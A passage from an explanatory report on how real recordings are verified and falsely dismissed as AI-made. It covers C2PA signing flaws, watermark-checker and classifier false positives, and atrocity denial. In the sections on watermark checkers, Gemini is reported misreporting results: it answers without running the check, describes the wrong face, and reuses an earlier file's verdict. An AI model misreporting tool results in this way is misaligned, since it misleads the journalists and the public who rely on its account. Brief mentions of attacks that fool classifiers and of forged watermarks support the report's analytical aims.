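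The flaw had made fakes look authentic, but the remedy also affected honest photographers. If someone had photographed a protest with the new feature switched on, a careful checker would now reject those files along with the pug. C2PA uses trusted time-stamps to show whether a certificate was still valid when a device signed a file, which can protect old pictures if the certificate later expires or a thief steals the key. Nikon had little choice because the flaw was as old as the certificates, so there was no earlier period when signatures had been safe.

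PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports, however, that the available tools did not check by default whether a certificate had been revoked. They still accepted Horshack's pictures unless he forced that check. Existing users could also keep signing new pictures as long as they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's online service. The same protest photograph could therefore pass in one tool and fail in another, and someone who wanted to discredit it could choose which result to publish.

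Revocation removes one reason to believe a picture, but it isn't evidence that the picture is fake. The protest photograph is then like any other unsigned photograph, and its photographer can still support it with the original file, the frames before and after it, and witnesses. But the public may hear "invalid credentials" as an accusation. The problem also lasted a long time. The feature had worked for about a week, and on 25 August 2026 Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that the signing service was still disabled.

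Some manufacturers try to verify more than the signature. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can test whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen. In December 2026 it covered only still photographs, so it could not have helped verify the bystander's video. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a white paper that summarises a technical study of C2PA, calls the standard promising but argues that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence.

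### Recordings without credentials

Even if signing worked perfectly, it could harm people who don't use it. As signed recordings become common, audiences may begin to distrust those without a provenance record. Young and colleagues share this concern, particularly for people who film human rights abuses but lack suitable tools.

How much a missing record should count depends on how many genuine recordings lack one:

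odds after = odds before × P(no record | genuine) / P(no record | fake)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a viewer thinks a video is 80 percent likely to be genuine (odds of 4 to 1), then finds that it has no valid provenance record. Suppose also that fakes never have one. If 95 percent of genuine videos also lack a record, the odds fall to 3.8 to 1, and the viewer should still be about 79 percent confident. If signing spreads until only 20 percent of genuine videos lack a record, the odds fall to 0.8 to 1, and the viewer's confidence should drop to 44 percent.

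Distrusting unsigned videos would then be reasonable on average but wrong for many individuals. Among people with old phones, or on platforms that strip records from uploads, 95 percent of genuine videos might still be unsigned. A viewer who applied the general figure to these people would penalise them for their phone or platform.

C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials. It says that signing is optional and that the coalition does not intend to create "a two-tier media ecosystem". It also advises against assuming anything about a file purely from whether it has a record. This advice is sound for now, because Young and colleagues expect most files to have no record until the standard is more widely used. But it will become harder to follow as adoption grows, because a missing record will become more informative.

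A more practical reply is to make signing available to the people who would otherwise lose out. The standard is free to use, and a record doesn't have to name the person who filmed. C2PA gives the example of a human rights defender who records police violence and passes the footage to an organisation, which removes identifying details and signs the edited version. Young and colleagues want secure signing to work offline, because people in dangerous places may have no internet connection. They acknowledge, though, that a conventional offline camera can't give high-confidence results without secure hardware, which the people who need it most may be unable to get.

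Checkers could also explain what a missing record means. A checker that shows only high-confidence results shows nothing for an unsigned video. Young and colleagues suggest that if audiences grow suspicious of such files, the checker could add a notice that it can't establish the file's provenance. They accept that other evidence may then have to settle whether the file is genuine. It is unclear whether viewers would read the notice as neutral.

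California's AI Transparency Act may speed up adoption of signed provenance. According to Young and colleagues, its duties for large platforms begin in January 2027, and cameras, phones and recorders made for sale in the state from January 2028 must let users include provenance data. A bystander who has an older phone, or who never turned the option on, would still record unsigned video.

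## Watermark checkers in public use: recorded errors and disputed claims

People can still run an unsigned recording through a public watermark checker. Google offers such tools, and OpenAI opened a separate page for images in May 2026, as Indicator reported that week. Most of what outsiders know about these tools' errors comes from journalists, fact-checkers and one photographer, who had reason to doubt the answers they got but did not run large trials.

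Misleading answers can have several causes, each of which calls for a different remedy. Forgery, harmless AI edits and accidental false positives can all lead to one. A chatbot may also misreport what the checker found or answer without running it.

### Three answers about one White House picture

In January 2026, the White House's X account posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes what happened when its journalists asked Gemini whether Google's AI had altered the White House version.

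They uploaded the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's picture. Gemini reported, citing SynthID, that the White House picture and the cropped copy were "likely generated or modified with Google AI" and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on these results.

A few hours later Google told the journalists that it couldn't reproduce the result, so they asked Gemini again. Its answer didn't mention SynthID, although the question named it. Gemini called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as "looking stoic", although the picture showed her in tears. Within an hour the journalists tried once more. This time Gemini cited SynthID, but answered that the picture was "not made with Google AI" and that another company's AI might have been involved.

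The chatbot, Gemini, made the error of calling the picture authentic. Its response showed no sign that it had run the watermark check, and it described the wrong face. Gemini may have confused the White House picture with Noem's if the journalists were still using the original chat, but The Intercept doesn't mention whether they were.

The two answers that cited SynthID are harder to explain. The Intercept points out that Google's system may have found a watermark that wasn't there, or may later have missed one that was. The chatbot could also have misreported one of the results, and there is some reason to suspect that it did. A checker computes its score from the file, so the same file should normally get the same score a few hours later, whatever the threshold. Gemini had also stated that markers in the files showed the use of Google's tools "to alter the subject's appearance", which a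 watermark can't reveal. That claim may have come from comparing the faces.

Google repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the original question, which The Intercept hadn't kept. The journalists did give Google the files and details that would have let it search its own logs. A spokesperson said that "none of us here have been able to" reproduce the result, and eventually said that the company had nothing to offer. Without the question or the logs, nobody outside Google can tell which layer failed.

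The Intercept's main finding held up because it didn't depend on Gemini. Noem's version showed a composed face, Levy Armstrong's attorney said he was there and she wasn't crying, and the White House treated its picture as a meme. Only the claim that Google's AI had made the change lost its support. If Gemini had flagged Noem's picture instead, a reader unaware of this other evidence could easily have believed the result.

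### A photographer's complaint

In February 2026 the photographer and journalist Georg Berg complained to Google that Gemini had wrongly labelled his photograph of four elderly men in traditional Swiss Alpine costume. His report to the company, *Systemic False Positive in SynthID Attribution for Professional Photography Workflows* (Berg, 2026), says that he shot the picture in his Canon's raw format, then adjusted the exposure and edited the men separately from the background in Adobe Lightroom, without generative AI. The file had a valid C2PA record of these edits, but Gemini still responded that "Most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI".

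Berg thinks the selective editing left statistical patterns that caused a false AI result from SynthID. He didn't test this, for example by checking versions of the picture with and without the edits. His theory would also better explain an error by an AI classifier than one by SynthID, which looks for one particular signal. An ordinary edit could resemble that signal by accident, but his report contains no evidence that it did. Part of his explanation seems to come from his conversation with Gemini, and a chatbot's explanation of a separate checker's result may be only a guess.

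In *The original disappears*, an article about the episode, Berg says he noticed the problem while using Gemini to generate variants of the same photograph. He had asked Nano Banana, Google's image generator, to put the picture in an infographic, and it redrew the scene, turning a man's tobacco pouch into a block of cheese. Google's tools normally watermark such output. If Gemini's answer was about a variant, or if Berg uploaded a variant by mistake, the watermark was real but belonged to a different file. He offered Google the raw file for analysis, which could have helped settle the question.

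Google replied "Won't Fix (Intended Behaviour)" one minute after Berg submitted the report. Berg concludes that Google knowingly accepts the false labelling of real photographs, which is a lot to infer from a reply he himself believes was automated. He had written to a programme for security vulnerabilities, which rejected the report as out of scope, and the reply referred to categories unrelated to his complaint. It also included the sentence "This is one of the most common issues reported", which Berg takes to mean that many photographers have had the same experience. In a standard reply, though, the "issue" could be almost any wrong answer from a chatbot.

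heise online's *Google's AI Blunder and Fresh Blood for MFT* (2026) repeated Berg's explanation as fact, without an independent test. His complaint remains one person's account of one picture, and the fault could lie with the threshold, the chatbot or a mix-up of files.

Berg's proposed remedy is sensible whichever it was. He wants Google to compare SynthID's result with any C2PA record before it labels a picture.

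A watermark can also reach a real photograph through forgery. Weatherbed (2026), in the Verge article *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, reported that in April 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID and to be able to strip its watermarks or insert them into other works. Google said the claim was untrue, and AI Productivity noted that neither side had offered rigorous independent testing. None of the errors that outsiders reported in 2026 appears to have been traced to a forger.

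### One verdict for two files

Lead Stories, an American fact-checking organisation, ran the clearest of these tests in July 2026. Its staff had been investigating a video that Gemini reported as watermarked in one chat and unwatermarked in others. Schenk's *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* describes how he looked for the cause.

Schenk tested Gemini on files whose history he knew. He had Gemini generate a picture of a robot and animate it into a short video, then took a phone photograph and a short clip of a colleague. In each of four separate chats, he uploaded two files, one after the other, and asked after each upload whether the file had a SynthID watermark. In all four chats, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file when he asked about the second.

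| First file in the chat | Second file | Error on the second file |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | AI picture | Watermark missed |
| AI picture | Real photograph | False positive |
| Real video | AI video | Watermark missed |
| AI video | Real video | False positive |

Schenk tested the files in both orders. Gemini cleared the real photograph when it came first and flagged it when it came second. A forged watermark, a low threshold or an AI feature in the phone would have affected the result in both positions, so the error must have arisen between the detection tool and Gemini's answer. Gemini displayed a notice each time that it was connecting to the tool, so a user would have had no reason to think the answer was left over from another file.

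Four chats are a small sample, but several colleagues reproduced the fault with their own pictures and videos. Gemini also failed to report the watermark in an AI-made video after checking an unmarked picture, so the fault carried over between file types. Schenk advised people to start a new chat for every file. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories by email, "We have implemented a fix for the issue you reported", and further tests by Lead Stories appeared to confirm the fix.

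The fault would have misled careful users in particular, since they might well have tested the checker on a known AI picture before uploading the disputed recording. Gemini would then have reported a watermark in the recording, and a screenshot of that answer alone would not have shown the earlier picture.

It is unclear when the fault began, so anyone relying on an older Gemini answer needs to know what else was in the chat. The fault could have affected Berg's photograph, because he was working with AI variants of it in Gemini. It can't easily explain The Intercept's original result, in which Gemini gave different verdicts on files in the same upload.

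### The McConnell hospital picture

In the same month, fact-checkers used SynthID to expose a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell. He had gone into hospital on 14 June and had made few public appearances since. The picture, which spread widely on Reddit and X, seemed to show him in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that on 8 July the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it and concluded that AI had generated it.

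Lead Stories reached the same conclusion with OpenAI's checker. *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026) reports that the watermark pointed to OpenAI's tools. Gemini doesn't recognise OpenAI's watermarks, so anyone who asked it about the picture would probably have learned only that Google's AI hadn't made it.

Payne also noticed that the tubes in the picture ran into one another without connecting to anything, the skin and gown looked waxy, and the machines in the background were distorted. Payne's searches of Google News and Yahoo News found no credible report that McConnell was on life support. Heavy compression might produce some of the same flaws in a real photograph, and a lack of news coverage proves little about a private hospital room. But all the evidence suggested that the picture was fake, and the watermark would have been hard to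 explain if the picture were real.

The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026) reports that the watermark survived as people took screenshots of the picture and shared them across platforms. Watermarks don't always survive screenshots, though. When eWeek's reporter tried the tools on a few pictures, OpenAI's checker recognised an original ChatGPT image but not a screenshot of it. This was a failure of the watermark or the threshold, because the mark had become too weak for the checker to report. Gemini recognised a cropped picture from Google's generator. As expected, each company's tool missed the other's images.

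A few days later, on 12 July, McConnell's office released a real photograph of him with his wife, Elaine Chao, in a rehabilitation facility, and people on X claimed that it was AI-generated or dated from 2023. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, reports that several forensic experts found no evidence of AI generation and that PolitiFact, the fact-checking site he writes for, found no earlier copy online.

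Some of the supposed proof was made with AI. One person posted what looked like an enlargement of the newspaper in the photograph, full of sharp but garbled text. *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear* (Thompson, 2026) found that AI had invented the text. In the real photograph, the newspaper was out of focus, and its layout matched that day's Washington Post sports section. The trick resembled the imitation attack that Young and colleagues describe, but it didn't require a forged watermark.

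Fact-checkers now use SynthID routinely. A Snopes writer says it appears in nearly all of the site's articles about fake images because it is convenient, though Snopes doesn't recommend relying on it alone. Schenk calls a watermark "a very strong indicator" of AI use, in the same article that documents Gemini reporting watermarks in real files. Both statements are reasonable if a fact-checker confirms the result with the right tool and looks for other evidence. But a fault in one company's checker could now affect many newsrooms at once.

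### Five politicians' images

Google's public website let people check images without asking a chatbot. Two weeks after it opened to everyone, on 21 October 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said the images weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

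The evidence about the files is weaker here than in Schenk's test. Schenk took his photograph himself, while Full Fact, which calls the images "apparently real", relied on statements from the people who posted them. A politician has an interest in denying the use of AI and may also be mistaken. An aide might have used a phone's AI tool to brighten a picture or remove a passer-by without mentioning it. The watermark would then be real, and the words "made or edited" would be correct.

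Google's decision to update the detector suggests that something was wrong on its side. The threshold may have been wrong, or the results may have been accurate but worded in a way that misled people about minor edits. The denials and the update alone don't show which.

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation unless the investigators checked a great many images or the public checker's threshold is lenient. At the 0.1 percent false-positive rate that Gowal and colleagues used in their tests, five accidental flags would take about 5,000 unmarked images on average. Somebody who checked 500 at random would expect half a flag, and the chance of five or more would be

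P(X ≥ 5) ≈ 0.00017, where X follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5

or roughly one in 6,000. This calculation assumes that the images were a random sample, and it would not apply if, for example, people had sent Full Fact pictures that the tool had already flagged. It also assumes independent errors. If the five images had gone through the same editing program, a single cause could account for all of them.

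The wording of a result affects how much damage it does. GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) reproduced a sample result that read "This media was made with Google AI", without the words "or edited". That may be right for the sample, a video of a raccoon eating a sandwich, but it would be badly misleading for a retouched photograph of a politician's constituency visit. Voss's *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (2026) says the detector can identify which regions of a partly edited image have the watermark. If the result showed those regions clearly, the politician could at least point out that the edit had changed only the sky, for example.

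Such disputes may become more common once the detector covers Apple's models. If Apple's tools mark retouched photographs as well as generated pictures, many people will have watermarked photographs on their phones that they don't think of as AI-made.

A checker can't avoid the problem by being lenient with politicians' pictures, because people do alter them with AI. In *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online*, the charity Full Fact traced the earliest copy it could find to an account that had also posted altered versions of real photographs by another Reform UK MP, Lee Anderson. In one, somebody had changed the ethnicity of his supporters and the words on their sign.

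### The missing error rate

All of these reports began with a suspicious answer, so they show that errors happen but not how often. Google doesn't appear to have published a false-positive rate for its checkers in everyday use. The number of people affected depends heavily on that rate:

false flags per day = files checked per day × share that are unmarked × false-positive rate

Google's checkers handle roughly one million requests a day. If half of those involved unmarked files, a share assumed here for illustration, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would produce 500 wrong flags a day, and a rate of one in a million would produce one every two days. Nothing in the public record rules out either rate. The totals exclude chatbot mistakes and real watermarks from harmless edits.

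Outsiders could measure how often the checker flags unmarked files. If the true rate is r, the chance that n unmarked files all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester would need to check about 3,000 unmarked files and get no flags. At roughly ten image checks a day in the Gemini app, that would take one person 300 days. The files would also have to resemble the recordings people argue about, such as dark phone videos that several platforms have compressed. Google could run the test much faster, and could publish separate figures for the watermark checker and for Gemini's answers.

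An update can also make earlier measurements obsolete. Schenk's results no longer apply to Gemini, and Full Fact's may no longer apply to the website. Without a public record of what changed and when, a person who finds an old screenshot can't easily tell whether the current tool would give the same result.

Who can get an error corrected also matters. Google is known to have made changes after two of these reports, both from established fact-checking organisations. Lead Stories used Gemini's feedback button and tried to reach the right team through a mutual contact. Berg had only his own photograph and a form to fill in, and he got a rejection within a minute. A bystander whose video was wrongly flagged would probably start from much the same position as Berg, and would need an answer while people were still arguing about the video.

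## AI classifiers, false positives and what a positive result is worth

An AI classifier may flag the bystander's video even if she never uses an AI tool on it, because classifiers rely on appearance alone. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) warns that wrong results from public classifiers can help people dismiss real photographs and escape accountability for wartime atrocities.

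### How a classifier reaches a verdict

Developers train a classifier on real and AI-made examples, adjusting it until the AI-made ones get higher scores. Anything that scores above a threshold, often 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, is classed as AI-made. The score looks like a probability but may not be a reliable one. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that was good at ranking one generator's pictures above real ones, yet only 35 percent of the generated pictures scored over 0.5.

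The classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, because nobody specifies what it should look for. Some classifiers respond to faint noise that generators leave in the pixels, and others to unnatural changes between video frames. Classifiers built on language models can also respond to whether the scene makes sense.

Some methods rebuild the picture and measure how much it changes. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, explains why this can work. Many generators produce a picture in compressed form and then use part of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to turn it into pixels. If the finished picture goes through the same autoencoder again, it changes very little. A photograph usually changes more. Pandey measures the change with

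s = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v))))

Here v is the picture, R(v) is the rebuilt copy, and φ turns each into a list of numbers that describes it. The cosine is 1 when the two descriptions point in the same direction, so a higher s means a smaller change and a stronger sign of AI. A cosine of 0.90 gives an s of 2.3, and 0.99 gives 4.6. The method depends heavily on having the right autoencoder. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, it detected all the test pictures from the generator SDXL when it used one version of SDXL's autoencoder, but only 7 percent when it used a nearly identical version.

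Classifiers can also learn differences unrelated to AI. Pandey found that every real picture in Chameleon, a popular test collection, is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only 1 of its 11,170 AI pictures is. A program that only measured width would get a nearly perfect score on Chameleon but couldn't tell whether the bystander's video was real.

### What makes a genuine recording look synthetic

Blur can mislead methods that rebuild an image with an autoencoder. The autoencoder loses fine detail, but a slightly blurred photograph has little to lose, so it comes back almost unchanged, as an AI picture would. Pandey tested one such method, AEROBLADE, at a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of real photographs. It flagged 48 percent of mildly blurred photographs in one collection and 23 and 25 percent in two others. Pandey's own classifiers mostly avoided the problem because their training included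 blurred photographs labelled as real. With those examples, one version flagged 4 percent of blurred photographs instead of 40 percent, but it also caught about 9 percentage points fewer AI pictures.

Night footage causes other problems. In low light, a phone amplifies its sensor's signal, which adds grain, and the autofocus may drift. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary real videos with real videos that had grain, unsteady focus, skewed motion or coloured fringes. D3, a classifier that measures changes between frames, had a false-positive rate 39 percentage points higher on the flawed videos. The rates of two other classifiers rose by about 20 points. These figures combine all four flaws, so they don't show how much of the increase comes from darkness.

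AI processing can leave the same trace that a classifier is trained to detect. Pandey passed real photographs through an autoencoder, which made no visible difference, and trained classifiers to recognise the copies. The best classifier flagged 98 percent of them, but classifiers trained on ordinary AI pictures flagged only 15 to 25 percent, so the risk of a false positive depends on how the classifier was trained. An upscaler that rebuilds a photograph with a similar network would presumably leave a similar trace, even if it changed nothing important in the scene. As phones and editing software apply more of these improvements, Young and colleagues think it will be hard to separate cosmetic changes from ones that alter the meaning.

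Gushchin and colleagues tested classifiers on pictures altered in 35 ways. JPEG compression and repeated compression mainly made purpose-built classifiers miss AI pictures, while newer compression methods that use neural networks mainly made them flag real ones. They also tested one vision-language model, the type of system that lets a chatbot interpret pictures. Every group of alterations made it flag more real photographs and miss fewer AI ones, which suggests that it treated damage in general as a sign of AI.

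### False positives on news photographs and disputed images

Researchers have begun to test classifiers on the kinds of pictures whose authenticity people dispute. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) introduced a test collection with a category for war and conflict. In *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025), Konstantinidou, Karageorgiou and colleagues found that classifiers that did extremely well on controlled collections struggled with pictures from major social media platforms.

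*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured false positives on 638 genuine photographs, mostly from news coverage, with public affairs and conflict as the largest category. Ten purpose-built classifiers wrongly flagged an average of 11.6 percent of the photographs, with individual rates from 1.7 to 26.5 percent. Six language models trained to spot fakes averaged 17.8 percent, and one of them, FakeVLM, flagged half of the photographs. Eight general-purpose models of the kind used in chatbots had the lowest average, 5.6 percent. They also caught 52 percent of the AI-made or AI-edited pictures, compared with 28 percent for the purpose-built classifiers.

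Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly flagged only 10 of the 638 photographs. That result may overstate its accuracy, because published news photographs could have been in the model's training data. The general-purpose models also relied on clues outside the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped the surrounding post from 126 AI pictures, these models' detection rate fell by 13 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, rejected a train scene because of a visible Sora logo, then accepted the same scene without it. A false logo on a genuine photograph might also mislead such a model, though Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

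False positives were much more common on disputed images from X. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected 10,866 images that appeared to be real but that X users had challenged for misleading captions. Three purpose-built classifiers flagged 25 to 31 percent of them as AI. Among general-purpose models, GPT-5-mini flagged 15 percent, Grok 4.1 Fast 21 percent and Gemma 3 31 percent. Grok is the AI system that X users mention most often in the notes they attach to misleading images, and the notes often link to its replies as evidence.

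Some of those flags may have been correct, because software had assigned most of the labels. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 92 percent of the "miscaptioned" labels on images. Even if the other 8 percent were all AI pictures that the classifiers had correctly flagged, the false-positive rate would still be about 8 percent for GPT-5-mini and about 22 percent for B-Free, a purpose-built classifier. Yu and colleagues measured a rate of only 3 percent for B-Free on published news photographs, so that result is a poor guide to its performance on disputed posts.

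### False positives on video and audio

Liu and colleagues tested 18 video classifiers on about 3,000 real clips and 7,000 AI-made or AI-edited ones, with a large share of crime, disaster, surveillance and war footage. They compressed every clip to imitate reposting on social media. At their usual thresholds, the classifiers wrongly flagged between 0.1 and 100 percent of the real clips. D3 wrongly flagged 44 percent. WaveRep wrongly flagged 0.5 percent, but it detected only 12 percent of the fakes. When the researchers adjusted each threshold to allow 1 percent false positives, no classifier detected more than 15 percent of the fakes.

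People didn't do well either. In a small test with 22 of the clips, 225 volunteers flagged about a third of the real ones as fake, and the AI specialists among them were no more accurate than the students.

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave video generators the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises. The generators produced fakes that began with the same scene. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of the real clips, seven purpose-built classifiers caught on average 6.7 percent of the fakes from open-source generators and 4.4 percent of those from closed-source ones. The classifiers flagged real and fake clips about equally often, so a positive result gave almost no information about whether a clip was fake.

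The chatbot models made very different errors. GPT-5.5 accepted more than 99 percent of the real clips but caught only 3 to 4 percent of the fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught just over half of the fakes, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged a little over a quarter of the real clips. The wording of the question could also change the results greatly. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, caught 85 percent of the fakes when the researchers asked for a simple verdict but 5.5 percent when they asked for a structured assessment. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what question it was asked.

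Comparable results for genuine voice recordings are harder to find. The commercial classifier that Müller and Debus tested flagged 4 of 100 genuine English clips before they added any watermark, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 percent. Young and colleagues call fake audio a difficult problem because voices, languages, accents, recording quality and compression vary so much. A low error rate on clear English speech may not apply to a shouted argument recorded from across a street.

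### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people are disputing 100,000 recordings, of which 20,000 are synthetic and 80,000 are genuine. A classifier catches 90 percent of the synthetic recordings and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine ones:

20,000 × 0.90 = 18,000 correct positives

80,000 × 0.05 = 4,000 false positives

4,000 / (18,000 + 4,000) ≈ 18 percent of positives are wrong

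The classifier flags 5 percent of genuine recordings, which is its false-positive rate. Someone looking at a screenshot of a positive result needs to know the chance that the flagged recording is genuine, which is 18 percent. This chance depends on how common fakes are. If half of the disputed recordings were synthetic, only 5 percent of the same classifier's positives would be wrong, but if 2 percent were synthetic, 73 percent would be wrong.

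Published tests can therefore make a positive result look more reliable than it would be in practice. Chrysidis and colleagues report that 79 percent of GPT-5-mini's positives were correct, but half of their test images were AI-made. In the invented population, where one recording in five is synthetic, only 48 percent of its positives would be correct at the same error rates. The table applies other measured rates to that population.

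| Classifier | Study | Test material | AI-made items caught | Genuine items flagged | Positives that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | – | – | 90% | 5% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yu and colleagues | Circulating fakes, news photographs | 60% | 1.6% | 9% |
| B-Free | Yu and colleagues | Circulating fakes, news photographs | 36% | 3.1% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | Chrysidis and colleagues | Disputed images on X | 55% | 15% | 52% |
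| B-Free | Chrysidis and colleagues | Disputed images on X | 53% | 28% | 68% |
| D3 | Liu and colleagues | Reposted video | 74% | 44% | 70% |

### Chance errors and deliberate ones

Now suppose people run the same 100,000 recordings through a watermark checker with a false-positive rate of one in a million. Among the 80,000 genuine recordings, the expected number of chance errors is 0.08. If half of the 20,000 synthetic recordings have the watermark and the checker catches 95 percent of those, it correctly flags 9,500. Only about one positive in 120,000 would be wrong by chance.

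Suppose also that forgers have stamped a copied watermark on 1 percent of the genuine recordings, and that the checker accepts every copy. This adds 800 false positives, so about 8 percent of all positives are now wrong. The one-in-a-million rate is still correct for recordings that nobody has tampered with. For genuine recordings as a whole, the false-positive rate is

(1 − s) × ε + s × q

where s is the share that forgers have stamped, ε is the chance error rate, and q is the share of forgeries that the checker accepts. With s at 0.01 and q at 1, the result is just over 1 percent. Making ε a thousand times smaller would hardly change it.

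The share of genuine recordings that carry a forged mark is unknown and may be close to zero, since nobody appears to have traced any of the checker errors reported in 2026 to a forger. But if more than about one genuine recording in a million carried a convincing forged mark, forgery would cause more of the checker's errors than chance does. Harmless editing could matter more. If AI noise reduction had left a real watermark on 5 percent of the genuine recordings, the checker would correctly report another 4,000 marks.

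A classifier's quoted error rate also leaves out deliberate attacks. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's classifiers could be roughly 95 percent accurate, but only for known generators and when nobody has manipulated the file to fool them. An attacker who can study a classifier's outputs may learn how to make it misclassify a chosen picture. In Microsoft's experiments, training a classifier on manipulated pictures cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 41 to 2 percent. Young and colleagues expect such training to stop less sophisticated attackers. They also recommend giving access only to trusted partners, limiting their queries and withholding confidence scores. They warn that people will trust the best classifiers most, which makes the remaining errors more damaging. Their main concern is missed fakes, but that trust also makes it more damaging when a classifier flags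 a genuine recording.

A screenshot may also show the only positive result from many checks. If five classifiers each had a 5 percent false-positive rate and made independent errors, the chance that at least one would flag a given genuine recording would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Real classifiers share some weaknesses, so the chance is probably lower, but someone who sees only the positive result cannot account for the negative ones.

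Forgers, too, would choose their targets. Suppose that 2,000 of the 80,000 genuine recordings make accusations that could seriously harm somebody powerful, and that all 800 forged watermarks are on those. Suppose 500 of the synthetic recordings make similar accusations, half of them have the watermark, and the checker catches 95 percent of those, or about 238. The share of the checker's positives that are wrong is still 8 percent across all 100,000 recordings, but it is 77 percent among the recordings that make such accusations.

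## Reported cases of genuine recordings dismissed as AI, and how newsrooms verify them

People already dismiss damaging recordings as AI-generated, and most do so without a forged watermark. In cases that journalists and human rights groups have documented, some people simply asserted that a recording was fake. Others cited a chatbot or a supposed forensic test, or circulated an AI-altered copy of the real picture.

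### Denials with no technical evidence

During Ghana's 2024 election, a video showed a vice-presidential candidate making controversial promises in a campaign speech. The candidate immediately called it a deepfake. anlen's *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (2025) points out that the event had a large crowd, a sign language interpreter and several cameras at different angles, which AI could hardly have faked at the time. The extra angles were probably more useful than detection software would have been. Specialists who ran AI detection tools on a suspected deepfake of a Ghanaian political figure got uncertain results, partly because of compression and the subject's darker skin.

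Less powerful groups also dismiss genuine images as AI-generated. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic. Iran's government has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, which helps explain why its opponents were ready to disbelieve a real picture.

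Many of these claims are probably honest mistakes. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Garbled lettering is common in AI pictures, but also on cheap mass-produced textiles. In May 2025, people also claimed that a video of cheering crowds at an aid site in Rafah was AI-generated. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot consider the video propaganda for the organisation that ran the site, so viewers had some reason to distrust its message even though the footage was real.

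### Invented and misapplied forensics

Other denials cited what looked like technical evidence. On 1 March 2026 Erfan Kouchari, a photojournalist for a state-affiliated Iranian outlet, photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. A wire service distributed his pictures, and outlets including The Guardian and The Telegraph published them. Soon afterwards an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that the pictures were "very likely all AI-generated images".

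In image forensics, a heatmap colours the parts of a picture that a program found irregular. For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) asked two specialists about the heatmaps posted on X. Nikos Sarris, a senior researcher at the MeVer group, said the heatmaps showed no meaningful flaws. He added that AI detectors typically judge a picture as a whole, while tools that look for older kinds of editing are more likely to map small regions. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of content, thought that AI had generated the heatmaps. Their legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense as a scale. Both specialists were judging by appearance, so their opinions aren't proof, but nobody had given any reason to trust the heatmaps.

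Kouchari answered on 2 March by posting his original and edited versions side by side. Both versions showed the same three people in identical positions, but one had flat natural light and the other was heavily processed. He wrote that "even uploading the raw photos and hundreds of other proofs" would not persuade his accusers. The post got 615 likes, and he later deleted it.

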